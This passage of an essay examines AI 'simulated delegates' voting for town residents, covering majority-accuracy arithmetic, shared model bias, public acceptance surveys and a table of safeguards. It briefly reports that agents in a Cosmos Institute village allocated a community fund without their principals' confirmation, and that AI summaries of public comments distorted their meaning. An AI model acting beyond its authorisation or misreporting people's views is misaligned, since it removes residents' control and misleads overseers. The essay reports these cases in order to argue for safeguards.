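C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. If the 101 voters are independent and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if all 101 are delegates that repeat the answer of one model, and that model is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right only 60% of the time.

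A fairly small amount of copying causes much of the loss in the group's accuracy. In the following table, some delegates repeat the model's answer and the rest answer independently, with each delegate still right 60% of the time.

| Delegates that repeat the model's answer (out of 101) | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 11 | 91% |
| 21 | 71% |
| 51 or more | 60% |

With 21 copies, the majority is almost always right when the model is right. When the model is wrong, 51 of the other 80 delegates have to be right to outvote the copies, which happens about 28% of the time. The overall chance that the majority is right is therefore about 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.71.

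Human voters aren't independent either. They read the same newspapers and follow the same parties, so the 98% figure overstates their accuracy. A model could also be right much more than 60% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, it would beat a committee of 11 independent voters who were each right 60% of the time, since their majority would be right only about 75% of the time. But the council could then ask the model once and treat the answer as expert advice, rather than seat a thousand copies and make one opinion look like widespread agreement.

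Delegates that run on models from different companies may still share errors if the models read the same material. Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* describes an experiment during Japan's lower-house election in February 2026. When a voter's policy positions leaned left, five AI models all recommended the Japanese Communist Party. The researchers traced the results to the sources that the models could access.

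Many of the council's decisions set people who want homes against people who want parking. These decisions have no right answer, so the jury theorem does not apply to them. The delegates' task is then to reflect what residents want, and a shared bias can still reverse a close vote, as the 86 and 64 errors did in the earlier example.

Lazar and Manuali add that democratic argument brings out facts that only a few people know, and that sometimes someone proposes an idea nobody held before. A delegate that extrapolates from an old interview is unlikely to do either. The town could keep some of this benefit by leaving proposals and public meetings open to everyone and using delegates only to find out what the rest of the town thinks.

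### The case for delegates

Defenders of simulated delegates compare them with the representation people actually have, whereas the discussion so far has compared them with an ideal citizen who reads, listens and votes. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* argues that representative democracy exists because everyone can't take part in every decision. Low and Duys note that between elections, people have little meaningful influence over what others decide for them.

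Elections are also a crude way to express a view. As Gudiño-Rosero explains, parties and candidates offer bundles of policies, so a voter who likes one party's housing policy and another's transport policy has to choose between them. A simulated delegate could support the first party on housing and the second on transport. This ability to choose policy by policy is the core of Hidalgo's case for augmented democracy.

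Citizens' assemblies allow much deeper discussion, but for very few people. They can often seat only 100 to 200 people and may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *AI and Collective Decisions*). Most people therefore wouldn't get a seat, and without a delegate they would have no voice at all.

A public meeting shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose 520 of the 1,000 residents support the flats, but only 60 people come to the meeting. Most of them live beside the car park, and those attending vote 45 to 15 against the flats. Delegates that were right 85% of the time, and wrong equally often about supporters and opponents, would produce about 514 votes in favour. The skewed delegates in the earlier example produced 498, which gave the wrong result, but 49.8% is still much closer to the town's actual 52% support than the meeting's 25%.

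The council could instead draw 101 residents by lot, pay them to read the proposal, and have them vote. On a question this close, such a group would side with the minority about one time in three, compared with about one time in ten for delegates with evenly spread errors. But the draw favours neither side, and the people in it can change their minds and explain why. When opinion is less evenly divided, a sample that small usually agrees with the majority. The argument that people would otherwise have no voice is therefore strongest for the many small decisions on which no town would pay for such a group.

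Lavi also answers worries about giving every citizen a delegate. Voters might support irresponsible policies, so Lavi says a constitution would still have to protect some principles from the majority. On privacy, Lavi argues that armies and banks protect digital secrets, and that many people already broadcast their political views. This argument is less convincing, because the secret ballot protects people from employers and relatives as well as governments, and a delegate's memory would reveal far more than a single vote. People who post their opinions have also chosen which ones to share.

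Lavi's most pressing worry is power. Someone with central authority would have to set up the system and then give that authority away, which powerful people seldom do. Lavi's only reply is a version of Pascal's wager, in which the idea has a small chance of happening if somebody develops it and no chance otherwise. That may justify research, but it gives a town no reason to trust whoever runs the first system.

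### Whether people would accept it

When asked in general terms, most people don't want AI to decide for them. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, only 3.7% chose to have an AI make community decisions on their behalf, though only 8.4% chose to have a person do so. Just under half (49.7%) preferred to decide for themselves with an AI helping them understand the issues. More people would let an AI represent their arguments (26.6%) than attend a meeting in their place (9.5%).

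Of the respondents, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives, but 65.8% said that AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it were more accurate than people. They evidently cared about more than the quality of decisions. The survey recruited people online, and two thirds of them were under 35, so it was not representative of any country.

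*Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) surveyed 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan, and found more support in both countries for AI that helped members of parliament make decisions than for AI that made decisions instead of them. Resistance to replacing them was especially strong in the UK. People who trusted their government were more accepting of both uses, while women and older people were more sceptical. An older German experiment, which *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) summarises, also found that people saw AI as more legitimate when it supported human decisions than when it replaced them.

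None of these questions described a delegate that a person sets up and can correct or dismiss, so someone who rejects "AI making decisions" may be imagining a single AI in charge of everyone.

In a survey experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, people in the UK read about officials or AI systems handling taxes, welfare benefits and bail. Descriptions that stressed the efficiency of AI raised trust in government but also made people feel they had less control. When the description mentioned that nobody could understand the decisions, reverse the reliance on AI or challenge the results, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply. The experiment was about public administration, but people could easily react the same way to simulated delegates. Residents might welcome the saved time at first, then object when they discover that they can't challenge a vote.

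People who have tried a delegate are more positive. Anthis and colleagues asked 746 participants to rate the fairness of each process. Ratings for being represented by an agent did not differ significantly from those for joining the discussion, and both were higher than ratings for giving an opinion to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Opinion split evenly when participants compared agents with a discussion among humans, which they had not tried in the study. But 80% were moderately or extremely worried that someone could manipulate such a system to gain too much influence. The budgets they discussed were also only an exercise, so nobody suffered a real loss.

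The hardest test of acceptance is what political scientists call losers' consent, people's acceptance of a decision that went against them. In an experiment by Fulay and colleagues, 181 participants voted on three workplace policies, such as a $30 minimum wage, and each time saw a decision against their own position. Some had earlier talked to an AI interviewer for about 45 minutes. Some saw a chart of other people's positions, based on a language model's predictions, and could hear recordings of those people describing their experiences.

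The interview made people feel more heard, by about half a standard deviation, but had no significant effect on their trust in the decision. The chart and recordings raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations among people who had not done the interview, but by only an estimated 0.18 (0.71 − 0.53) among those who had. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interview made people feel more invested in the process, so losing annoyed them more. A town that used delegates would have to interview every principal, so it might get only the smaller gain in trust.

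The experiment also shows why acceptance doesn't prove that a procedure is fair. To make everyone lose, the researchers chose which profiles each person saw, so that supporters of a policy saw a crowd that opposed it and opponents saw a crowd that supported it. People who saw these selected crowds trusted the decisions more than people who saw no crowd. The deception was reasonable in an experiment, but a council or a software company could use the same method to win consent for a rigged result.

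### Letting elected members decide

Team Mirai, a Japanese political party that the software engineer Takahiro Anno founded in 2025, uses AI much less radically. It uses AI tools to help gather and organise proposals from the public, but its elected members decide what to do with them. Voters who dislike the result know who is responsible and can vote against them at the next election.

This division of work avoids most of the objections about authority. The members debate, hear from opponents and can change their minds. A mistake by the AI might make them miss a good suggestion, but it doesn't take away anyone's vote. The arrangement also fits the surveys, in which people were more willing to let AI help politicians than replace them.

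This arrangement gives residents less power than a delegate would, because the members can ignore every proposal. The AI can also distort the comments it passes on to members. Lazar and Manuali report that when researchers used language models to summarise comments to an American government agency, the summaries often changed the meaning in small but important ways. Lazar and Manuali also worry that a summary will drop an unusual point, such as a few people's warning that a policy would seriously harm them. Members should therefore be able to read the original comments, and someone should regularly check a sample of the summaries against them.

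A town could combine the two approaches by sending the delegates' predictions to its elected councillors as advice. If the councillors rejected a proposal that 80% of delegates supported, they would have to explain why. Residents would gain some influence, and the councillors would still be responsible for the decision.

### What each use would need

The safeguards should become stricter as delegates gain more power over the outcome. Each use in the following table must meet the requirements in its own row and in every row above it.

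| Use | Additional requirements |
|---|---|
| Rehearsal, to try out a consultation before holding it | Residents' consent; their help in choosing the questions; a public account of who built the system and what it can't capture |
| Advice to councillors | Independent testing against residents' own answers; a way for each resident to inspect and correct what her delegate said |
| Drafting and shortlisting | A final ranking by residents or a random sample of them |
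| Votes that take effect only if the principal confirms them | Identity checks; one delegate each; a plain description of the proposal; a deadline |
| Binding votes without confirmation | Errors too small to change the result; withdrawal before the count; appeal; a named official who answers for failures; regular renewal by an ordinary vote |

Even a rehearsal needs some of these protections. Luo and colleagues warn that an imperfect simulation can gain authority once it enters the official record, because later decision-makers treat it as established. Suppose a rehearsal predicts that few disabled residents would mind losing the parking bays, and the council cites that prediction in its case for the flats. The council would then be using a guess about disabled people as evidence against them.

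Luo and colleagues therefore set three preconditions. Policymakers should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results, simulate people without their participation, or simulate without accountability. Participation means that the disabled residents help choose what the simulation measures, compare its results with their own experience, and have a formal chance to dispute the council's conclusions, rather than only being asked for comments at the end. Whoever commissions the simulation should not control the testing. These rules are for simulated populations, but most apply equally to delegates. A resident who consents to an interview has still not helped choose the model or the questions.

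Cosmos Institute drew up its own list after the agents in its village allocated a community fund without their principals' confirmation. It calls for principals to ratify, or confirm, what their agents have done, and for rules on identity, standing, the weight of each seat, correction, withdrawal, recusal, appeal and human responsibility. Some of these are familiar from ordinary elections. For example, the town has to decide whether someone who moved in last month gets a delegate, and make sure nobody has two.

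Whether a delegate should recuse itself, meaning stand aside because of a conflict of interest, depends on what the delegates are doing. In a referendum, the owner of the land next to the car park may vote like anyone else. But if delegates are awarding grants, as they did in the village, a delegate whose principal has applied for the money should not take part.

Withdrawal needs a clear time limit. Participants in Fell's study could edit or delete their agent's description at any time, but had a month to withdraw from that stage of the research. A resident should be able to withdraw her delegate's vote until the votes are counted, and delete her interview at any time.

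If residents are asked to ratify their delegates' votes, the council must decide how to treat people who don't respond. Suppose it sends all 1,000 residents their delegates' votes and 300 people confirm or change them. If silence counts as approval, the other 700 votes may be counted without anyone having looked at them. If silence counts as abstention, the result depends on 300 people, who may differ from the rest, but that is still five times as many as came to the meeting. Abstention seems much better for a binding decision. It keeps part of the benefit of delegates, because confirming a vote is quicker than working one out from scratch.

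Residents may also confirm whatever vote their delegate has filled in. To measure this, the council could send a random half of the residents a blank ballot and the other half a ballot that their delegate has filled in. If the second group supported the flats much more often, the delegates would be influencing votes as well as predicting them.

An appeal has to be able to change the outcome. If the flats passed by 520 votes to 480, and the delegates of just 20 residents had wrongly voted yes instead of no, correcting their votes would produce a tie. An official who upheld that many complaints should have the power to order a new vote, and the builders should not start work until the deadline for appeals has passed.
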